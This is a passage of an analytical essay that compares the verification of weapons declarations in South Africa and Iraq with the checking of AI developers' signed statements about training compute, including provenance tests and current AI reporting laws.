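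South Africa's government was willing to be open because it wanted to end the country's isolation and had already given up the bombs, but its openness did not extend to all its weapons programmes. According to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, an article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, the nuclear programme was the only one of the three whose dismantlement was internationally verified. Project Coast, the chemical and biological programme, was still running while IAEA inspectors were checking identification numbers in the vault.

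## Iraq: a denial that inspectors could not confirm

Inspectors caught North Korea and Syria leaving things out of their signed declarations, but they could not confirm Iraq's last declaration, which was largely true. In December 2002 Iraq's government declared that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had made the truth hard to establish by lying for years and by secretly destroying weapons that it was supposed to show to inspectors. In March 2003 the United States and Britain, convinced that the declaration was false, led an invasion.

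### The demand for a declaration

Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s and invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After an American-led coalition drove its army out, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It then had to accept their destruction, removal or neutralisation "under international supervision". The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and made the IAEA responsible for inspecting the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could also select undeclared sites for inspection.

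The declaration covered what Iraq held at the time, so it needed no look-back date. But the resolution kept the ban on buying Iraqi exports, including oil, until the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Any of the five permanent members could block that agreement for as long as it had doubts. Iraq would therefore stay under sanctions if it could not account for its old weapons, even if they were gone.

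### Destruction in secret

Iraq submitted its first declaration on 18 April 1991, admitting to some chemical weapons and missiles, according to *UNSCOM*, a United Nations chronology. Iraq falsely denied having biological and nuclear weapons programmes.

UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). In early July 1991 Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, ordered his staff to destroy weapons that Iraq had kept back. By Iraq's account, they got rid of filled bombs and warheads, tanks of chemical and biological agent, and missiles, all without inspectors present. Iraqi officials later said they had kept the weapons for two months because they thought the country's existence was threatened, and had then destroyed them because the weapons would "complicate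 matters and prolong the process" with UNSCOM.

Iraq said it had destroyed most of the documents too. It later gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of spoken orders to remove any evidence of the nerve agent VX.

Iraq could not destroy its undeclared weapons in front of inspectors without admitting that it had lied about them in its declaration. It destroyed them in secret instead, which broke the rule that destruction be supervised and left no reliable record of what it had destroyed.

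### "Full, final and complete"

The Security Council wanted a "full, final and complete disclosure" of each programme. Iraq submitted several over the following years. Until 1995 it presented Al Hakam, the factory where it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin, as a civilian plant. By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted it had produced germs and toxins on a large scale, but claimed it had never put them into weapons.

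Five weeks later Kamel fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of papers, photographs and videotapes from his chicken farm. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Kamel told UN inspectors in Amman that all the weapons had been destroyed on his orders. He was mostly right, but the inspectors had good reason not to rely on his word, because he had run the programmes and helped to hide them.

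Iraq made new disclosures in 1996 and 1997 that were more truthful than its earlier ones but also showed that those had been false. It changed its count of anthrax bombs and warheads several times. These admissions damaged Iraq's credibility, and UNSCOM became more suspicious and made its inspections more intrusive.

The inspections ended in December 1998. The next year, a UN panel concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone but that important issues remained unresolved, according to the Arms Control Association.

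### The declaration of December 2002

Iraq let inspectors back in after nearly four years, under the threat of an American invasion. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, adopted on 8 November, gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its weapons programmes. According to the passage quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a "further material breach" of Iraq's obligations.

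On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, which largely repeated its disclosures of the 1990s. It declared that it had carried out no banned activities since the inspectors left in 1998 and had no remaining banned weapons. On 19 December the inspectors told the Security Council that the declaration contained little new information. The same day the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called its gaps "another material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

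UNMOVIC's list of 6 March 2003 grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters, each with suggestions for what Iraq could do. Much of the missing information concerned people and purchases. For example, Iraq had named fewer than 132 specialists in its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's database listed more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at one site.

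Inspectors also had less to work from than in 1991. Iraq had declared chemical weapons and missiles then, and inspectors could often uncover more by questioning its account. For the years after 1998, Iraq denied having any banned weapons or programs, and UNMOVIC had no stocks or weapons plants of any kind to inspect.

### Following the anthrax

For anthrax, UNMOVIC tried to calculate how much Iraq had held in bulk, meaning in tanks instead of bombs or warheads.

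| Entry in the account | Litres |
|---|---|
| Production that Iraq declared for 1989 and 1990 | 8,445 |
| Left in bulk after filling weapons, according to Iraq | about 3,400 |
| Extra production that UNMOVIC suspected | about 7,000 |
| Total in bulk, on UNMOVIC's estimate | about 10,000 |
| Destroyed in bulk, as far as inspectors could confirm | unknown |

The suspicion of extra production rested on several pieces of evidence. UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq's total stock of biological agents was 7,000 litres larger than declared. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. If that plant and Al Hakam had both run during the first two weeks of 1991, they could have produced about 7,000 litres. This would have used about 140 kg of yeast extract, a nutrient for growing bacteria, and Iraq had reported 167 kg as lost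 or stolen.

UNSCOM had earlier calculated much higher figures of 15,000 to 25,000 litres based on the missing nutrients and 22,000 to 39,000 litres based on the available equipment. But these were estimates of what Iraq could have made, and it may have made far less.

Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. Inspectors found live anthrax in samples from the disposal site, so Iraq had evidently dumped some there, but they could not tell from the samples how much it had dumped or when.

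UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam for the war. It doubted that officials had brought the anthrax back that summer, when they were cleaning the plant and could expect inspectors at any time. It therefore concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

The evidence did not fully support that conclusion. UNMOVIC had good reason to doubt that Iraq destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam, but Iraq could have destroyed it elsewhere and lied about the location.

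Iraq tried to supply some of the missing proof in early 2003. It dug up a site where it had destroyed weapons in 1991 and proposed a way to measure the VX it had dumped, about 1.5 tonnes made in 1990. UNMOVIC doubted that the measurement would be accurate enough. Even a perfect result would not have settled what UNMOVIC considered the real issue, which was whether the VX had been pure and stable enough to store. Iraq had also produced stock lists from the end of 1990 with no VX on them. But the lists left out even the 1.5 tonnes that Iraq admitted making, so they could not show that it had made no more.

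### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American defence secretary and the director of central intelligence sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. Its leader, Charles Duelfer, recounts in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The group could question captured officials and read captured files, and there was no longer an Iraqi government to obstruct it.

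The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* largely confirms the denial of 2002. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and saw no credible sign that Iraq had made more. The group found only a few old, abandoned chemical munitions. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons, and probably its bulk agent, by the end of 1992.

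Some details of the denial were false. Iraq's intelligence service had run undeclared laboratories that worked on poisons, and one official had kept seed stocks, the starter cultures for growing germs, until 2003. Iraq had also developed missiles that exceeded the 150 km range limit, but it declared them and was destroying one type under UNMOVIC's supervision when the war began.

The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* supports much of UNMOVIC's reasoning about anthrax. Iraq had probably left thousands of litres out of its declarations, and it had moved and destroyed agent at undisclosed sites. A scientist told the group that Iraq had destroyed three tons at one of them. At another, Radwaniyah, staff had dumped chemically deactivated anthrax on ground surrounded by the barracks of Saddam's Special Republican Guard. According to The Washington Times (2005), Iraqi officials kept denying that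 the missing anthrax had ever existed. The main reason they gave was fear of how the regime would react if it learned what they had dumped within sight of a presidential palace.

So officials were lying to hide where they had disposed of the anthrax, a motive an outside inspector could hardly have guessed. The group thought it very unlikely that any undeclared anthrax had survived until 2003.

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. The evidence for this is weaker, because the group found no written plan and relied heavily on what his subordinates had understood from "infrequent, but firm" remarks. Many of these men were prisoners worried about prosecution. Their accounts are reasonable evidence of what Saddam wanted, but not of what he would have done. Even a completely honest declaration about weapons would not have covered his wish to rebuild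 them.

Duelfer added that Saddam wanted the world to think he had more than he did (PBS, 2004). The group found that Saddam's officials all regarded Iran as the main enemy in the region. If Duelfer is right, Saddam was trying to convince the inspectors that he had disarmed while keeping Iran unsure, which would help explain why he cooperated so grudgingly.

### Who had to prove what

Before the war, people disagreed about whether Iraq had to prove its weapons were gone or its accusers had to prove they still existed. UNMOVIC wrote that "the onus is clearly on Iraq", and the United Nations described Iraq's duty to cooperate as immediate, unconditional and active. The case for placing the burden on Iraq was strong, because it had made the weapons, knew better than anyone what had happened to them, and had created the gap in the evidence by ignoring the rule on supervision. If inspectors had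 to prove possession, a government could protect itself by hiding its weapons well and destroying its records.

Others argued that missing records are not evidence of weapons. Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, said in 2002 that inspectors had verifiably eliminated 90 to 95% of Iraq's capability and that the remainder, though unaccounted for, did not pose a threat. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against assuming that unaccounted-for chemical agent existed, though he did not rule it out. In a March speech published by Al-Bab, he asked Iraq for credible accounts or, "if they exist", the banned items themselves.

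Placing the burden of proof on Iraq was a fair way to decide whether to lift sanctions, since Iraq had accepted the terms and then broken them, but it was a poor way to find out whether Iraq had weapons. For example, UNMOVIC suggested that Iraq present any remaining anthrax or provide evidence of its destruction. A government with no anthrax and no records could do neither, so it would look the same as a government hiding a stock.

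The unanswered questions also made weak intelligence easier to believe. Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was producing biological agents in trucks, and UNMOVIC found their reports "reasonably consistent", although it had no direct access to their sources. The Iraq Survey Group found no such trucks and had "severe doubts" about the credibility of the story's source.

UNMOVIC accepted that some questions might never be settled, and suggested that stronger monitoring could partly make up for this. Monitoring could have made new production risky, though it would not have established what happened in 1991. In hindsight, monitoring was the better course, but its opponents could reasonably reply that Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998 and had let them return only under threat of war.

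### Why a true denial counted for so little

Earlier lies make a later denial less convincing. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a government has a banned weapon, and that a government without one will always say so. If a government with the weapon would admit it nine times in ten, a denial should lower the outsider's estimate to about 9%. If it would admit it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. After Iraq's false denials in 1991, few outsiders would have expected it to be candid, so its true denial in 2002 changed few minds.

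If inspectors had been present in July 1991, they could have counted the bombs, measured the tanks and taken samples before anyone emptied them, so outsiders would have had more than Iraq's word. A government that destroys a banned weapon without witnesses loses its best proof that the weapon is gone. South Africa also dismantled its bombs in secret, but it kept the uranium and enough production records for inspectors to check the amount. Iraq poured its anthrax into the ground and destroyed most of the files. Even with the country occupied and many former officials in custody, the Iraq Survey Group could not document that all of the anthrax was gone.

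## What a finished AI training run leaves behind

Suppose an AI developer signs a statement that it has trained no model using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) since 1 January 2027. A year later, inspectors visit its data centre, which has 10,000 AI chips. In South Africa and North Korea, inspectors could test a declaration against uranium, plutonium and waste, and could work out when the plutonium was separated. Computation leaves no such material, and a chip that spent a month training a model looks and works like one that spent the month answering customers' questions.

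Training does leave evidence, because the developer had to buy or rent chips, pay for electricity and employ people who knew what they were working on. Much of this evidence would still be on record, or in somebody's memory, a year later, but little of it shows what the chips were computing.

### The size of the run

How long a run takes depends on the number of chips and the speed of each. Assume that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is 40% of a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵. These figures roughly fit the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that training commonly reaches about 50% of peak, so 40% is slightly cautious. The run then needs:

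10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

The developer's 10,000 chips could do this in 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the data centre draws 14 MW and uses nearly 10 million kWh over the run. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, the run costs about $14 million. If the chips were faster, each doing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, 4,000 of them could finish in the same 29 days.

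The result is much smaller than the effort that went into it. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 600 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which could hold three copies.

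### During the run and a year later

Daley calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes a similar case for monitoring computing power. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can restrict, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

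Most of this visibility ends with the run. During the run, inspectors at the site could measure the power going to the chips and the traffic between them. Afterwards the chips are used for other work, and the run's physical signals survive only if someone recorded them at the time.

Even during the run, power and heat are better evidence that a data centre exists than that it is training a model. A satellite might reveal an undeclared building, but the developer in this example has declared its data centre and never denied that it was busy. The chips there would also draw power and give off heat while serving customers, so an outsider who saw 14 MW going in could not tell from that whether they were training a model.

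Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". This is a serious objection to relying on late evidence to stop a run, but such evidence can still show that a signed declaration was false, so it matters how much of it survives.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare ten ways to detect forbidden training or hidden data centres, including satellite images, customs and financial records, inspections and whistleblowers. They want early warning, so several of the methods work best while the activity is going on. Inspectors who arrived a year later might hope to find the following:

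| Trace | Who controls it | How long it lasts | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The buyer, the seller, banks and customs | Usually years, in accounts and customs files | How much computing the developer could do |
| Electricity records | The power company and the data centre | Usually years for bills, often less for detailed readings | That the site was busy, and roughly how busy |
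| Satellite heat images | Governments and satellite companies | Indefinitely, if somebody took them and kept them | That the building was running when the satellite passed |
| Network and scheduler logs | The data centre's operator | Until the operator deletes them | Which jobs ran, where and for how long, if the logs are genuine |
| Saved intermediate models | The developer | Until the developer deletes them | That a particular run took place and how it progressed |
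| The weights | Anyone with a copy | Indefinitely | That the model exists, but not by themselves who trained it or when |
| Published products | The developer, though outsiders can test them | While they are available, and longer if outsiders saved the answers | That the model existed by its release date, with clues to its size and origin |
| Staff memory | Current and former employees | Years, though details fade | What the run was for and who ordered it, if they talk |

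Outsiders hold the purchase records, electricity bills and satellite images, but can learn little from them about what the chips computed. The best records of the computation are the logs and the saved intermediate models. The log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would show a job that occupied 10,000 chips for a month. Developers also save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. A full series of these copies would be strong evidence of a run, but the copies take up a lot of space, so deleting them would not look suspicious.

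Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as one way to defeat a data centre inspection. Comparing logs with electricity use, as inspectors did in South Africa, is a much weaker check in a busy data centre. If someone relabelled a month of training as customer service, the electricity use might look much the same.

The inspectors' position improves if the developer rented its chips, since the cloud company would have its own records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use their allocation logs, billing records and usage data to report each customer's total FLOP to the American export control agency twice a year. The formula is simple:

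FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. A bill for 7 million chip-hours would be hard to overlook, and the cloud company might have no reason to hide it. But a bill records how long a customer had the chips, and the customer could have used them for many things besides training.

People may be the best source on what the computing was for. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. A secret run in a known data centre would involve researchers, the officials who ordered it and probably the staff who manage the chips. If the data centre were also secret, builders, suppliers and finance staff could know about it too. Employees who had never heard of the run might still notice that the declaration did not match their own work.

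Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. The Soviet germ weapons programme partly supports both views, since insiders exposed it, but the first defected 14 years after the ban took effect.

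### How exact the accounts must be

Inspectors could instead try to account for everything the chips did that year. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests this for developers that want to prove they have not trained a model above a limit. A developer would have to show that none of its jobs contributed to such a run, and that those jobs account for the full capacity of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

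In a year, the 10,000 chips could do 1.26 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP over about 88 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 8% of that. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for more than 92% of those chip-hours, the rest are too few for such a run. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require them to confirm more than 99%.

The number of chips matters as much as the limit:

| Size of run | On 10,000 chips | Share of their year | On 100,000 chips | Share of their year |
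|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 0.8% | 7 hours | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 8% | 3 days | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 289 days | 79% | 29 days | 8% |

A developer with 100,000 chips could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about three days. The largest developers are therefore the hardest to check against a fixed limit, though other parties would worry about them most. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful systems had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months. If that continued, the largest runs of 2026 would be about 16 times as big as those of 2024, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would no longer stand out among a leading company's other work.

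Confirming 92% of the chip-hours is also hard. Inspectors may be able to confirm how many FLOP a job needed, but the number of chip-hours it should have taken depends on utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and how well engineers have set it up.

Suppose an honest developer kept its chips busy all year on permitted work, at 40% of peak speed. It declares 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the inspectors confirm every job. To be safe, they assume that a skilled developer could have reached 50%. At that speed the same work would have taken only 70 million chip-hours, which leaves 18 million of the year's chip-hours unexplained, enough for three runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

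An assumed utilisation of 40% would clear this developer, but it would also clear one that reached 50% and used the spare 18 million chip-hours for secret training. Baker and colleagues recognise the risk of false alarms. They suggest estimating the best utilisation developers can achieve in practice and, if necessary, helping an honest developer reach it. That could work for future training, but it is too late for a year that has already ended. UNSCOM risked a similar false alarm when it estimated Iraq's anthrax from the capacity of its equipment.

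Even small variations in training speed matter for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.8% of the year's useful computing on 10,000 chips, which is less than that variation.

Electricity records do not solve the problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips that power records alone are a weak check. Even with the most extra information the paper considers, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to about 6% of the chips' theoretical peak capacity. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up about 3% of the 10,000 chips' peak capacity over a year (8% of what they can usefully do), so it would probably fit within that margin.

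All these figures depend on inspectors knowing about every chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites too. Even a perfect account of one data centre would not show what the developer had done with chips elsewhere.

### Estimating a model's date, size and origin

Inspectors who can question a model may learn something from its answers about how the developer made it. Several research groups have developed such tests, mostly for purposes other than arms control.

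Language models learn about the world from their training text, so their knowledge of the news usually drops off around the time that text ends. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. They put the questions to many models and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. The results were often close to the cutoff dates that companies had declared:

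| Model | Declared cutoff | Last main drop in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff works much less well. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Declared dates can be wrong too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events a few months after its stated cutoff. It says the release date is the firm upper limit on how recent that information can be, unless the company later adds newer information to the model's instructions.

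In the example, the model's answers are better evidence that the developer trained it after a given date than that the developer did not. If the model correctly describes an unpredictable event in June 2027, and did not get the answer from a search tool or its instructions, the developer must have trained it in some way after that event. If its answers include nothing after 2025, the developer may still have trained it in 2027 on old text, because developers choose the training text, whereas plutonium decays at a fixed rate. The developer may also have trained the model to decline questions about recent events, which is why Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals separately.

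Knowledge of recent events does not prove a large recent run either. Claude Sonnet 4 had a drop in February 2023 before the one in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it first on text up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer material. A developer could do most of its training before the look-back date, and a small update afterward would still give the model knowledge of recent news. The test can date the training text, but it cannot show when the developer used most of the 10²⁵ FLOP.

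Two recent methods estimate a model's size from what it has memorised. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model cannot deduce such facts, so it has to store them, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size from 19 developers. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. A range that contains the true size 90% of the time runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

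*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's minimum size by having it complete passages from widely copied works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, because larger models tend to remember more of the text. On 19 models of known size, the estimates followed the true sizes closely, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). A second test compares the sizes of two models. When it identified one as substantially larger, it was right about 90% of the time, and it detected about 90% of the pairs in which one model was substantially larger.

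These results are impressive for methods that need only a model's answers, but they are less useful for testing a declaration about FLOP. For example, Li's method might estimate that a model has 300 billion parameters, with a range from 100 to 900 billion. If the developer used between 5 and 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives a range from 3 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training run could have used well under the limit or eight times the limit.

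Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are harder to assess. Their training FLOP depend mainly on the parameters in use, but Li found that factual knowledge follows the total number more closely. An estimate of the total could therefore greatly overstate the training compute. An uncooperative developer could also distort the results. Nikolić explicitly assumes that nobody is trying to hide the signal, and Li notes that a model trained to refuse many questions will seem smaller than it is.

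Tests of origin may help more. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether one model is a modified version of another. The tester sends both models many varied prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes match too, so the tester measures how often they do and checks whether the suspected pair matches much more often. The test needs access to the suspected parent, so it cannot trace a product back to a model the developer keeps secret.

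*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of training examples to test whether one model descends from another. Models predict recent training examples better than earlier ones, and developers shuffle the examples at random. If a suspect model does better on examples that came later in somebody else's run, it probably descends from that run, since an unrelated model's performance should not track the same random order. The tester can set a provable limit on the rate of false accusations. A company that suspected theft could use this test if it had kept its training order. Inspectors looking for a secret run would need the order from the developer they were investigating.

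Li offers a test that does not need such records. Two models that give the same wrong answers to obscure questions probably have a common origin, and this pattern can help distinguish an updated model from one trained from scratch. In the example, if a product released in late 2027 looked like a new model rather than an update of the old one, inspectors could ask which run in the accounts had produced it.

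All these tests require access to the model. If the developer trained a model in secret and used it only internally, inspectors would first have to learn that it existed.

### Not training a model and not holding one

A developer could truthfully declare that it has trained no model above the limit since the look-back date and still hold one that it trained earlier or got from someone else. Accounting for the developer's chip-hours would not reveal bought, copied or stolen weights, because copying a file takes almost no computing.

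A declaration that the developer holds no such model is in some ways harder to test than a declaration that it never trained one. Training takes a month's work by 10,000 chips and the staff involved, whereas the finished model is a 600-gigabyte file that could be on any drive in any building. Inspectors can search the developer's main storage, but finding nothing there would do little to rule out a copy on a drive in someone's desk.

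Using the model is easier to notice than storing it. Serving many customers takes a lot of chips, and outsiders could run the origin tests on the product, which they couldn't do on a copy that nobody used. If the product ran on a model stolen from another company, that company might recognise its own work.

Conversely, a developer could train a model above the limit, delete every copy and then truthfully declare that it holds none. It would still have broken its promise not to train one, and the deletion would have removed some of the best evidence.

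Neither claim is good evidence of what the developer's models can do. Li cites an estimate that the capability of models relative to their size doubles about every three and a half months, so that on some standard tests a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023. If both learned from the same amount of text, the smaller one would need only a tenth of the training FLOP. Li found no such improvement in the recall of obscure facts, which still depends on size. But most governments worried about AI are likely to care more about reasoning and following instructions, and on those abilities a developer could match an older, larger model while staying well under the limit.

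Daley notes that a developer can also add new capabilities to a model it already has, without another training run, by letting the model do more computation when it answers. He accepts that a limit on training governs "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself", and expects that inspectors will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. A developer that kept a large model from 2026 and gave it far more computation per question could become much more capable in 2027 without making its declaration false.

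## Statements that AI laws already require from developers

Several governments already require AI developers to make formal statements about their models. Nearly all these rules apply only to companies that have trained a large model, so other companies usually file nothing. Regulators therefore receive hardly any denials of such training that later evidence could contradict. The nearest precedent for a signed denial is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never put into force.

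### The American proposal of 2024

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else in the United States. Every quarter, they would have had to email the bureau if they were carrying out, or planned within six months, either of two "applicable activities":

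- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second.

The count included whole-number operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not have avoided the count by switching number formats. A cluster at the threshold would have about 100,000 chips like the H100, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

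A company that had notified the bureau and then had nothing more to report would have had to send an "affirmation of no applicable activities" in each of the next seven quarters. For example, a company that reported a training run in April 2025, finished it by July and planned no others would have had to email an affirmation every quarter from July 2025 to January 2027. After that, it would not have had to send anything until it had something to report.

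The bureau's introduction to the rule described this duty more broadly, but the rule itself limited it to companies that had already sent a notification. A company that had never reported a large run would not have had to deny one, so the bureau could not have used filings to distinguish an honest small company from one hiding its first large run. Under the nuclear ban treaty, by contrast, even states with nothing to declare submit a statement.

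The affirmation would also have covered very little of the past. A company could have filed on 15 April, decided on a run five days later and finished it by the end of June. In July, the rule's text would have required it to list activities planned for the next six months, which would not have included the finished run. The bureau probably did not intend this gap, since its introduction to the rule also mentioned activities during the past quarter. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, recommended covering activities up to the date of each notification.

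The proposal did not require an officer to sign the affirmation or swear to it. The bureau could have proposed a stricter version, because the Defense Production Act, on which it relied, allows the government to take sworn testimony and inspect a company's books and premises. A company that emailed a false affirmation would still have risked prosecution, since American law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency, even without an oath.

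After receiving a notification, the bureau would also have asked who owned and possessed the model weights. That question would have covered more than training, but a company that had only bought or copied someone else's model would not have had to send the notification that prompted it.

President Biden had ordered the reporting in October 2023, and the bureau had sent companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

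### The European notice at 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, roughly companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market, to report models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it, so the notice can come before training ends. The provider may argue that its model does not pose the large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risk, but it must still report the model.

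The total includes every stage that improves the model before release, such as the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training text. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a provider can estimate the total from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. That margin is reasonable given how much utilisation varies, but a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and sent no notice.

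The duties began on 2 August 2025. A provider whose model was on the market before that day has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems. Like the NPT's 1967 cutoff, the 2025 date depends on an event that outsiders can observe. Outsiders can usually establish when a company released a model, but not when it trained one.

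The guidelines do not require a provider to retrain an older model to undo what it did in the past. They also let the provider explain why some information about the model's training data is missing. A dishonest provider could abuse this allowance, as a state could abuse the similar one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether intentionally or through negligence.

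A company that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP does not have to tell the Commission so. But providers of smaller general-purpose models must generally record how much computation they used and hand over the record on request, though many openly released models are exempt. If the Commission asked such a provider for its figure, the answer would amount to a denial that it had reached the threshold, and a false answer could bring a large fine. The Act's duties fall mainly on companies that put their models on the market, so it is weaker against a developer that never does.

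### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have set a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and their laws focus on how developers manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and expects them to work as a national standard, since the developers operate across the country (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

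All three count later fine-tuning and other major modifications towards the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its main training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model counts as a frontier model under the state laws. The Commerce Department's threshold applied to a single run, so the developer might have argued that neither stage reached it.

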